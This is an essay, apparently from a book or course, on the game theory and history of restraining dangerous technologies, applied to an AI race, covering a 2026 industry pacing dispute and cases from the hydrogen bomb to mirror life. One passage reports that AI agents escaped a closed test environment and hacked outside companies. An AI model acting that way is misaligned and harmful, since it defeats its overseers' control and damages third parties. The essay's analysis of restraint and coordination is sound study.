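In a race to build superintelligence, finishing first might be decisive. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) considers two countries in such a race. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, but he wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

In his example, if your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance that you lead the world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. So if the rival is going to rush, you have reason to rush as well, both because winning lowers the risk of extinction and because you prefer the world that would follow.

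If neither country rushes, safety researchers have more time, and the risk of extinction falls to 10%. The resulting world order is between the other two in value. A country that rushes while its rival holds back therefore raises the risk by 40 percentage points.

Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on how good these futures would be, but a rough illustration helps. Let extinction be worth 0, a world led by your country 1, a world led by the rival 0.5, and a shared order 0.75. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to win. The expected values for your country are then:

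| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The top left figure, for example, is a 90% chance of a future worth 0.75. If the rival holds back, you do better by holding back, and if it rushes, you do better by rushing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each will go after the stag only if he expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, rushing would be better whatever the rival did, even though both countries would be better off if neither rushed than if both did.

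The difference matters because trust can solve a stag hunt. With these values, your country should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since a country that assumes its rival will rush will rush itself, and the rival will then rush too. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* similarly mocks people who think they might build a "god-machine" but consider trying to coordinate with others delusional.

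The result depends on the numbers. If a world led by the rival were worth less than about 0.11, and a shared order were still halfway between the two, rushing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The same would be true with the original values if going slowly left the risk of extinction above one in three. But Carlsmith points out that rushing against a rushing rival may add to the danger, because either project could go wrong. If two rushed projects together brought the risk above about 73%, holding back would be better whatever the rival did.

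He doesn't claim that the real incentives favour restraint. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush anyway, and won't want an agreement either.

Companies may be in a worse position than countries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a company that slows down alone risks commercial defeat. Executives who care mainly about their own firm may consider a rival's victory almost worthless, even if which firm wins matters little to everyone else, and that is enough to turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But a government can bind all the companies in its country at once, which is why Carlsmith is relatively hopeful about domestic regulation.

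### Burning a lead and dropping out

A company can also restrain itself without waiting for a law or an agreement, and Carlsmith describes two ways of doing this. In "burning a lead", a company that is ahead slows down and spends the time on safety, but speeds up again before its rivals overtake it. In "dropping out of the race", it slows down or stops even though it will fall behind.

How long a leading company can delay a new level of capability by holding back depends on how far behind its competitors are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 38 tests to place 179 AI models on a single scale of capability. The most capable models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten, from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of one another. At that rate, the tenth model was a little over four months behind the first.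 The estimate covers only models that had test results in 2025, so it doesn't account for what companies had kept private.

A four-month lead would be just long enough for the 3.6-month pause in one of Bostrom's scenarios, in which launching the system today would carry a 20% risk. It would be much too short for the 1.3 years he recommends when that risk is 50%. A company can also use up the same lead only once, so it would have to get ahead again before it could pause over its next system. If every company races to get ahead so that it can pause later, none of them may have much of a lead.

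Dropping out has no such time limit, but the remaining companies carry on. Carlsmith lists several reasons a company might drop out. It might think the danger is too great, hope the others will then hurry less, or want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow. It might also refuse to be the one that destroys humanity, even if somebody else will.

Glover discussed that last motive as the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn said that a simple, brave person takes no part in lies, even if lies come to dominate the world. Glover admired people who live this way but rejected the principle, because keeping oneself free of wrongdoing may leave someone else worse off. He also thought the principle relied on the disputed idea that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

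In the two-country example, the risk of extinction is 55% if both countries rush and are equally likely to win. If the more careful country drops out, the risk rises to 60%, which is a large increase to accept for the sake of avoiding blame. If the less careful country drops out, the risk falls to 50%. Both may believe they are the more careful one, and at least one of them is wrong. Anyone who stays in the race for the sake of safety therefore needs evidence that would convince an outsider that they are more careful.

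A company that drops out can still do safety research and publish it for the others to use. It would have more staff free for the work, but it couldn't study the newest systems unless its former rivals gave it access.

### What an agreement would cost

Only a collective slowdown restrains the companies and countries that would otherwise carry on. Carlsmith supports serious efforts to arrange one and thinks a large coalition of countries could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. Training them takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which depend on a handful of suppliers, and large data centres are hard to hide.

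But he concedes that it would have serious drawbacks. His greatest concern is concentration of power. Within a country, a regulator can approve a company's system without owning any AI itself, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft they didn't build. No comparable neutral body exists between America and China. International inspectors would probably need to see valuable technical secrets before approving an American system, and America would expect some of those secrets to reach China. Countries could avoid this by putting all the research into a single shared project or by letting one powerful country enforce the rules, but either arrangement could give a few people enormous control over everyone else.

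Policing research would be harder than policing chips, because a small team can work on better methods in an ordinary office. Carlsmith writes that the surveillance needed to be sure nobody was doing so would be "extremely scary in itself". Democratic countries might also lose their current lead over authoritarian ones. He criticises advocates of AI safety for being too unwilling to admit this trade-off.

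Delay also means living longer with other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, and a badly designed pause could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. These are good reasons to prefer a slowdown that people can adjust as they learn more, but weaker reasons against preparing for one, since a government that has the means to slow down can still decide not to use them.

### The most optimistic group decides

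The rivals discussed so far have wanted to win, but a harmful project can go ahead even if everybody involved cares only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain how in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several groups could each carry out the same project alone. Each judges independently whether the project would do more good than harm, and each sometimes makes mistakes. Whether the project goes ahead then depends on the group that most overestimates its value.

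If each of N groups has a probability q of wrongly judging a harmful project to be good, the probability that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

If each of five groups independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to proceed, the chance that at least one does is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). With twenty groups, it is 88%.

One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a few European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so and hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

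The 41% depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. AI companies hire one another's staff, read the same research and compete for the same customers, so they are likely to be wrong at the same time. If their errors coincided perfectly, the chance that anyone would go ahead would be only 10%, but then all five would go ahead together. Their shared commercial interest probably also raises each company's chance of error.

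The unilateralist's curse counts against the excuse that someone else will build it. If four groups have studied a system and declined to build it, the fifth should ask whether it has noticed something the others missed or has made the largest mistake. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which each group becomes less willing to act alone. Groups can follow it by requiring a higher estimate of a project's value before acting. In their model, a group that is the only one able to act should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. If four groups could act, each should wait for an estimate above 1, which is the typical size of an error. Groups can also hold a vote and abide by it, or at least imagine how one would turn out.

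It isn't obvious who should vote. A vote among the groups able to carry out the project leaves out those who abandoned the necessary research because they thought it was dangerous. In AI, it would exclude any company that had dropped out of the race, as well as everyone else who would have to live with the result.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that progress often depends on mavericks. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. Under the principle, it seems he should have kept quiet. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that a wider vote, including members of the public, might have supported Ellsberg. The objection still has some force, especially where others can correct a maverick's mistake, as when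 a scientist publishes an unpopular theory that can later be refuted. It is weaker for a release that kills 100 million people, because nobody can undo it.

The curse can also block good projects. If a good treaty needs the consent of five countries and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will refuse. So under the principle, a country should also avoid relying on its own judgement alone to reject a slowdown that all the others support.

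### Would it be safer to use everything now?

Even if everyone agreed to hold back, they might create an overhang, a gap between what they know how to build and what they have built that could later close suddenly. This is probably the best safety argument for building the maximal system, because people can adapt to progress in small steps if they use each advance as soon as they know how.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of which answers are better. The method makes models more obedient, but also more useful and easier to sell. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply by the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes Christiano as saying that without the method people would underestimate AI for longer, "slowing progress now but leading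 to faster and more abrupt change later". He also argued that safety researchers contribute only a small part of total progress, and that others would have had more and more reason to develop the method anyway.

Conjecture answered that there is no clear line between closing an overhang and discovering a new capability. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having the model write out its reasoning. For a few years, only a small circle of people around a text game called AI Dungeon knew about it. Publicising the technique closed an overhang, but it also advanced the whole field, because companies began training models to reason this way and the models became considerably more capable.

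Conjecture also doubted that others would soon have done the same work, because few researchers were at the frontier and they faced little commercial pressure before ChatGPT. It added that a small early advance can make later ones happen sooner, and that if every safety researcher dismissed their own contribution as small, the contributions would quickly add up.

Recent evidence on algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into capability, supports part of each argument. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Later work by Ho and colleagues found faster improvement, about sixfold a year. If large training runs paused for two years while research continued at those rates, the same computers could do the work of 8 to 36 times as many after the pause. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief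 science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were ahead of every earlier model, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

So Christiano was right that an overhang can build up quickly. A rule that restricted only the size of training runs would not prevent this, and would become easier to evade. Carlsmith calculates from the 2024 estimate that a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. At a sixfold annual gain, it would take about 15 months.

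But if most progress comes from better methods, then using every known method is a large part of progress. That supports Conjecture's position. Research also needs computing power, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for it. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly if a pause leaves researchers with fewer computers for experiments, so a pause that covers research as well as training should create a smaller overhang.

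The argument also assumes that people will use the warning that gradual progress gives them. Events in 2026 provide some support for this. Axios attributes the growing pressure for government action partly to what companies disclosed about their own systems. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. But the second warning, in July, came from an actual break-in. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

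A developer can often provide the warning without releasing the system. It can test what its existing models can do and tell the public and the government the results, while keeping the most dangerous methods to itself. That would prevent much of the surprise that worries Christiano, without requiring anyone to build the maximal system.

### The pacing dispute of 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By early August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

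Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) supported them, arguing that without preparation it would be too late to coordinate, or people would have to do so by much worse means.

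OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that the July break-in had forced it to pause its own training. So a company can stop alone, at least briefly, when it is alarmed enough.

In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In November Amodei set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he still opposed a general pause. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block training it considered too risky. A company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

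David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies bending regulation to their own advantage, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones, and because Amodei and his rivals would all benefit if no newcomer could catch up. But the waiting period would mainly restrict the company with the strongest model, which could well be Anthropic. A legislator worried about capture could keep the waiting period, exempt small developers from the other requirements, and have people with no stake in the industry write the tests.

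The proposed wait is also short. Even without a law, a company with a four-month lead could wait once and still be ahead, but a second wait would erase its lead. That is a good argument for making the rule apply to everyone.

It would not apply in China, however. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear a slowdown in one country would hand the lead to Chinese developers. According to Willison, Amodei warned again in Anthropic's statement on open-weight models that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than America's, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Carlsmith describes an earlier proposal of Amodei's, from 2024, in which a coalition of democracies would restrict its adversaries' access to chips, use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries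 that cooperated.

Critics could call that strategy a Cold War tactic, and the criticism matters for safety as well as diplomacy. A government that expects its rival to use a lead for military domination will put a very low value on a world led by that rival. If the value is low enough, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and that government will rush even if it is sure the other side would hold back.

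## What happened when people who knew how to build something held back?

In the 2022 AI Impacts essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace argued that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people assume, and that societies often slow or decline valuable technologies because of worries about safety or ethics. She thought people who expect a rival to rush often give up too easily on holding a technology back. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), and vaccines against group A streptococcus, bacteria that kill about 500,000 people a year. American regulators barred human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

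One objection is that such lists mix restraint with lack of demand. Few people want to be cloned, and utilities have turned down nuclear power stations because of the price as well as the danger. Even within one case the two are hard to separate, since safety rules add to the price of a nuclear power station. Grace herself suggests that some of the weapons on her list may not be useful.

Another of her examples, penicillin, doesn't involve restraint. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. This delay doesn't show that people can decline a technology they want. The streptococcus vaccines are better evidence, because researchers wanted to test them and regulators said no. The histories of the hydrogen bomb, recombinant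 DNA, mirror life and Golden Rice also involve deliberate decisions, and they turned out very differently.

### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with an all-out effort to build "the Super", a hydrogen bomb in which an atomic (fission) bomb would ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, what it should do.

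The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. The advisers couldn't say whether any particular design would work, and they thought only a full test could show that. They were more confident that if a design did work, adding more deuterium, which was cheap, would make the explosion larger without limit.

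None of the eight members present endorsed a high-priority programme. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, signed an annex recommending that the United States never produce the bomb. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that the dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They didn't think an American Super would deter the Soviets from building one. If the Soviets used theirs, they thought America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. They also hoped to set an example by limiting "the totality of war".

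The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wrote a separate annex that called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Their language was stronger, but their plan depended more on what other countries did. They wanted the President to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop such weapons, and they thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke it. This is roughly what a hunter should propose in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice only if the others cooperate too.

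In effect, the advisers recommended a limited system over the maximal one. They were not against more powerful weapons in general. In the same report, they called for more work on tactical atomic weapons, asked the commission to study expanding production of nuclear material, and strongly favoured "boosters", which would use a little fusion fuel to improve a fission bomb.

Their restraint lasted three months. The advisers had no power to decide the question, and the commissioners wrote, in a report printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they couldn't finally resolve it either. Nobody had proposed the Fermi–Rabi pledge to the Soviet Union when President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

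In 1949, knowledge of how to build the Super was still very incomplete. In August 1950 the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos (1950) reported that it was "still impossible to say" whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or economically sensible. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design only in early 1951, and in November 1952 the United States tested a device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The advisers in 1949 were therefore declining to find out how to build the Super, rather than declining to build something they already understood.

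Some of the opposition to the hydrogen bomb faded partly because the technical doubts did. The committee wrote that its reasons came "in large part" from the technical nature of the weapon, and the Teller–Ulam design, which Oppenheimer called "technically so sweet", removed those doubts. The advisers' commitment was also less clear than it sounded. In testimony reprinted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said the committee had told the commission that its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". When counsel reminded him that the annex said "never" and asked whether it opposed only a crash programme, he replied, "No. It opposed the program."

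Truman overruled the advisers, so one can only guess what would have happened if he had followed their advice. The physicist Herbert York reviewed the decision in 1975, after the government had declassified their report. His Scientific American article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, describes their opposition as "basically correct". The dates of the Soviet tests give this view some support. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that relied partly on fusion in 1953 and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, so the United States could have waited and still had some time to change its mind. It would also have had very large fission bombs, such as the 500-kiloton one it tested in November 1952, which was more than 30 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

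But Soviet physicists had begun work on fusion weapons before Truman's decision, and American restraint alone would probably not have stopped them. A mutual pledge might have, but nobody tried to arrange one. The case for waiting is relatively easy to make because the advisers knew of no civilian use for the bomb, so no patients would have died for lack of it.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford had combined bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in laboratory animals. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, his colleague Robert Pollack worried that such molecules might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg stopped the work because he could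 not be certain that his staff were safe.

Berg's private decision to give up a tumour-virus experiment didn't bind anybody else. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself, and the gene worked. Other laboratories then asked Cohen for plasmids. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them were planning the same experiment that Berg had given up two years earlier.

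In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold back together. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked them to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it;
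- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

The signatories admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that the pause would mean postponing or even abandoning some worthwhile experiments. They wanted it to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, and they called for an international meeting early the following year.

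Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it for the seven months it lasted. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The summary statement of the Asilomar Conference recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. For the least risky experiments, researchers would wear laboratory coats and avoid eating or smoking at the bench. For the riskiest, they would work behind airlocks, shower on the way out, filter the exhaust air and use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

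Researchers were still not supposed to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes, or to grow more than ten litres of any culture that could make harmful products. In mid-1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research in America, issued detailed rules. Its middle category of biological containment required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

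The restraint held partly because it covered only a few kinds of experiment and researchers knew that a meeting would soon reconsider it. The NIH could also withhold money from anyone who ignored its rules. And scientists had reason to fear harsher restrictions if they didn't regulate themselves. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) describes how the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban on recombinant DNA research, which would have stopped the work at Harvard and MIT.

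The moratorium probably did not prevent a disaster. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that researchers had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and that the overwhelming view was that the people who had seen no risk were right. The pause also did little harm, because it slowed research only briefly and the NIH relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. Much of that evidence came from experiments done under containment, which a permanent ban would have prevented.

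Berg thought the main gain was public trust, because the scientists who raised the alarm were the ones with most to lose from a pause. He had organised the 1975 Asilomar conference, so he was hardly a neutral judge of it, but he doubted that a similar conference could settle later disputes, such as those over embryo research, because commercial interests and deep ethical disagreements had become involved. The 1975 meeting had largely avoided such matters by discussing only laboratory hazards and leaving biological warfare and the genetic modification of people for later.

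### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all its molecules reversed. No existing organism could evolve into one, because it would have to reverse all its molecules at once. But scientists might eventually build one.

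A few researchers had hoped to build mirror cells. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found two American grants from 2019, worth nearly $4 million in total, for researchers at Yale and the University of California, San Diego, to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". But nobody yet knows how to build one. Chemists can make some large mirror molecules, but not every part a cell needs, and biologists have not assembled even an ordinary bacterium from nonliving parts.

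In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which some of them had worked towards. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without much resistance. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. It could still find food, because some bacteria can live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. The scientists, most of whom had been sceptical at first, could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

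Adamala and colleagues also considered building mirror bacteria that depended on a nutrient found only in laboratories. This might prevent an accident, but anyone who had such a bacterium could fairly easily engineer the safeguard away. They therefore recommended stopping earlier, with funders refusing to support work aimed at creating mirror bacteria and nobody making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

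They asked for no new restrictions on most individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as long-lasting drugs. Chemists can make those molecules without mirror bacteria, so not building the bacteria gives up very little that anyone needs. Among real cases, this is about the closest to the laboratory's limited system.

The restraint on mirror life has held so far. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) also reported that no groups were known to be working on it. In November 2026, Glickstein and colleagues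 wrote in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that nobody had created it and that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

Two years of restraint is weak evidence, though, when a mirror cell would take at least another ten to build. The temptation will be greatest once the work becomes easy, and useful research is making it easier. Ireland notes that biologists are improving mirror molecules for medicine while others try to build ordinary cells from scratch, and that together these could give somebody most of what they need to make a mirror cell. Late in 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that grew out of the warning, said that people needed to do more to prevent this.

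People disagree about how broad the rules should be. At a debate in Geneva, reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher argued for a few clear, narrow red lines rather than broad frameworks that try to anticipate every danger. Narrow lines are easier to agree on and restrict less medical research. But if the last permitted step is close to making a living cell, crossing the line takes little effort.

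Enforcement will also have to reach across borders. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work with China from the start, on the grounds that materials and skills are spread too widely for secrecy to succeed and that an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. Governments have more reason to hold back than they did with the hydrogen bomb, because a government that released mirror bacteria could not protect its own crops or citizens. That should deter most states, but it would not deter a terrorist group that wanted to do as much damage as possible.

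### Golden Rice

Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, the inventors of Golden Rice, did not hold back. They announced in 2000 that they had added genes to rice so that the grain contained beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization estimates that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. A second version in 2005 contained up to 23 times as much beta-carotene as the first.

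People other than its developers held Golden Rice back. Greenpeace and other campaigners opposed it because they distrusted genetically modified crops and thought better diets and vitamin capsules were safer remedies for vitamin A deficiency. Regulators demanded years of tests that an ordinary new variety would not have needed. No country let farmers grow the rice commercially until the Philippines did in 2021, and in April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit after a petition by farmers' groups and Greenpeace.

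The best-known estimate of the harm comes from the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, who calculated in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014) that India lost about 1.4 million life-years over a decade because of the delay. Andreessen had this sort of loss in mind when he called preventable deaths a form of murder. In a 2016 letter, more than 100 Nobel laureates asked how many poor people must die before the world considers opposition to the rice a "crime against humanity".

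Wesseler and Zilberman modelled a government that could approve Golden Rice or wait for more information, and calculated how costly approval must have seemed to make waiting worthwhile. The answer was at least $199 million a year, which they took as a measure of the opposition's power. They did not investigate who caused the delay, but assumed that the rice was ready for use from 2000 and that the government's reluctance explained the whole delay. If plant breeders had not finished the rice by then, the calculation wrongly attributes to opponents years in which there was nothing to approve.

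There is good evidence that the breeders weren't ready. In *Disembedding Grain* (2016), the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued that the main obstacle was that researchers had not yet produced a version of Golden Rice that grew well enough, rather than opposition from activists. The International Rice Research Institute had reported in 2014 that its Golden Rice yielded less than the local varieties farmers preferred. In 2017 Haritha Bollinedi and colleagues reported that when they bred one version into Swarna, a popular Indian rice, the plants were stunted and pale because the added DNA had interrupted a gene they needed for growth.

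Potrykus blamed regulation, and he has a point. Strict rules made it slow and expensive to try alternatives, so they may have contributed to the technical delays that Stone and Glover describe. Protesters also destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013. Opposition probably lengthened the first decade's delay, but nobody has measured by how much. The opponents' role in the Philippines is much clearer from 2024, when a court revoked the rice's permit at their request.

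The size of the loss is also uncertain because it depends on how many people would have eaten the rice. Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated in 2006 that Golden Rice could reduce the harm from vitamin A deficiency in India by 59% if the government supported it and people ate it widely, but by only 9% on pessimistic assumptions. The figure of 1.4 million life-years therefore reasonably illustrates what is at stake in delaying a cheap remedy, but it is a poor measure of Greenpeace's effect.

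### When restraint lasts

How long people held back is a bad guide to whether they were right to. Golden Rice stayed off farms for more than two decades, although the danger was small and the likely benefit large. The hydrogen bomb's opponents had a much stronger case and lost in three months. An important difference is how much influence the people who stood to lose from delay had. Children short of vitamin A had almost no influence over regulators or campaigners, while the officials who feared falling behind the Soviet Union could take their case to the President.

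Restraint also depended on who had the power to decide. Berg's private decision to stop didn't prevent others from planning the same experiment, and Oppenheimer's committee could only make recommendations. The recombinant DNA moratorium worked because it covered nearly everyone able to do the experiments. But they would have found it harder to agree if one laboratory had expected to gain a decisive military advantage, or a fortune, by ignoring the others.

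People found it easiest to hold back when they could keep most of the benefit. Biologists who gave up mirror bacteria could still make mirror drugs, and those who joined the moratorium had plenty of other experiments to do. The hydrogen bomb doesn't fit this pattern neatly. The advisers offered better fission bombs as a substitute, but the government refused to settle for them, apparently because fear of a rival mattered more.

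A definite procedure for ending a pause may also help. The scientists who called for a pause in 1974 promised a meeting, held it within a year and relaxed their rules as they learned more. Opponents of Golden Rice never agreed on what evidence would satisfy them, so they could easily keep asking for more. There are too few cases to tell how much each of these conditions matters, and the cases are famous partly because they were unusual.

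A long pause in AI, of the kind some people called for in 2026, would have to withstand both a rivalry like the one over the hydrogen bomb and the loss of benefits like those of Golden Rice. Both pressures were weaker during the recombinant DNA moratorium, and neither has yet arisen over mirror life.

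## How should the impact of work be judged before choosing it?

When Paul Berg gave up his tumour-virus experiment, he removed only part of the danger, because other laboratories were willing to do the work. Anyone choosing a project has to consider how much difference their joining would make, which can be very little even when the project matters enormously.

### What would have happened otherwise

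Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person does some work and what would have happened if they hadn't. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. If Bell had kept teaching deaf pupils, people would probably have had telephones almost as soon, so his counterfactual impact was much smaller than the telephone's importance.

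Technical brilliance and commercial success are poor measures of impact. A company can earn a fortune by taking customers from an equally good product. Gains on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, help nobody by themselves. If a new model correctly diagnoses 90% of simulated cases instead of 80%, patients benefit only if doctors use it, and only until another model would have reached 90% anyway.

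An estimate of the impact of taking a job has to include the person who would otherwise have taken it. Suppose an engineer could prevent 100 deaths a year on a malaria project, and the runner-up for the post could prevent 90. If she takes the job, he goes elsewhere and prevents 30, for a total of 130. If she leaves it to him and takes her second choice, where she could prevent 50, the total is 140. Joining the malaria project would therefore prevent 10 fewer deaths a year, even though she is the best person for it. Glover similarly said of weapons research that a scientist who refuses a job is free to do something more useful.

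### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

People who haven't chosen a field yet can't compare particular jobs in this way. A cruder test asks how much good it would do to solve a problem (scale), how readily extra effort makes progress on it (tractability), and how little effort it already gets (neglectedness). With suitable definitions, the three factors multiply:

- Scale is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
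- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that gets solved when the workforce grows by 1%.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person increases the workforce.

Good done by one more person = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Here is the calculation for two invented diseases:

| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Deaths prevented by solving 1% of the problem | 10,000 | 500 |
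| Share of the problem solved by 1% more researchers | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Researchers now | 10,000 | 50 |
| Increase from one more researcher | 0.01% | 2% |
| Deaths prevented by one more researcher | 10 a year | 100 a year |

Disease A kills twenty times as many people, but an extra researcher does ten times as much good working on disease B.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) advise AI safety researchers to consider the same three factors. They suggest that people may neglect a problem because it lies outside most researchers' skills, concerns rare disasters or the distant future, or doesn't seem respectable. They think a problem is more likely to be tractable if it has a benchmark on which researchers are making progress.

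A field can also be empty because its problem is hopeless, in which case one more researcher achieves nothing. The formula accounts for this only if people estimate tractability separately instead of assuming that neglected problems have easy discoveries left. Using the formula to measure benefit also assumes that progress on the problem is good. General AI capability looks like a large and tractable problem, but if solving more of it raises the risk of catastrophe, the formula measures how much harm an extra person does. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that capability is "obviously not neglected".

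### Counterfactual credit and Shapley credit

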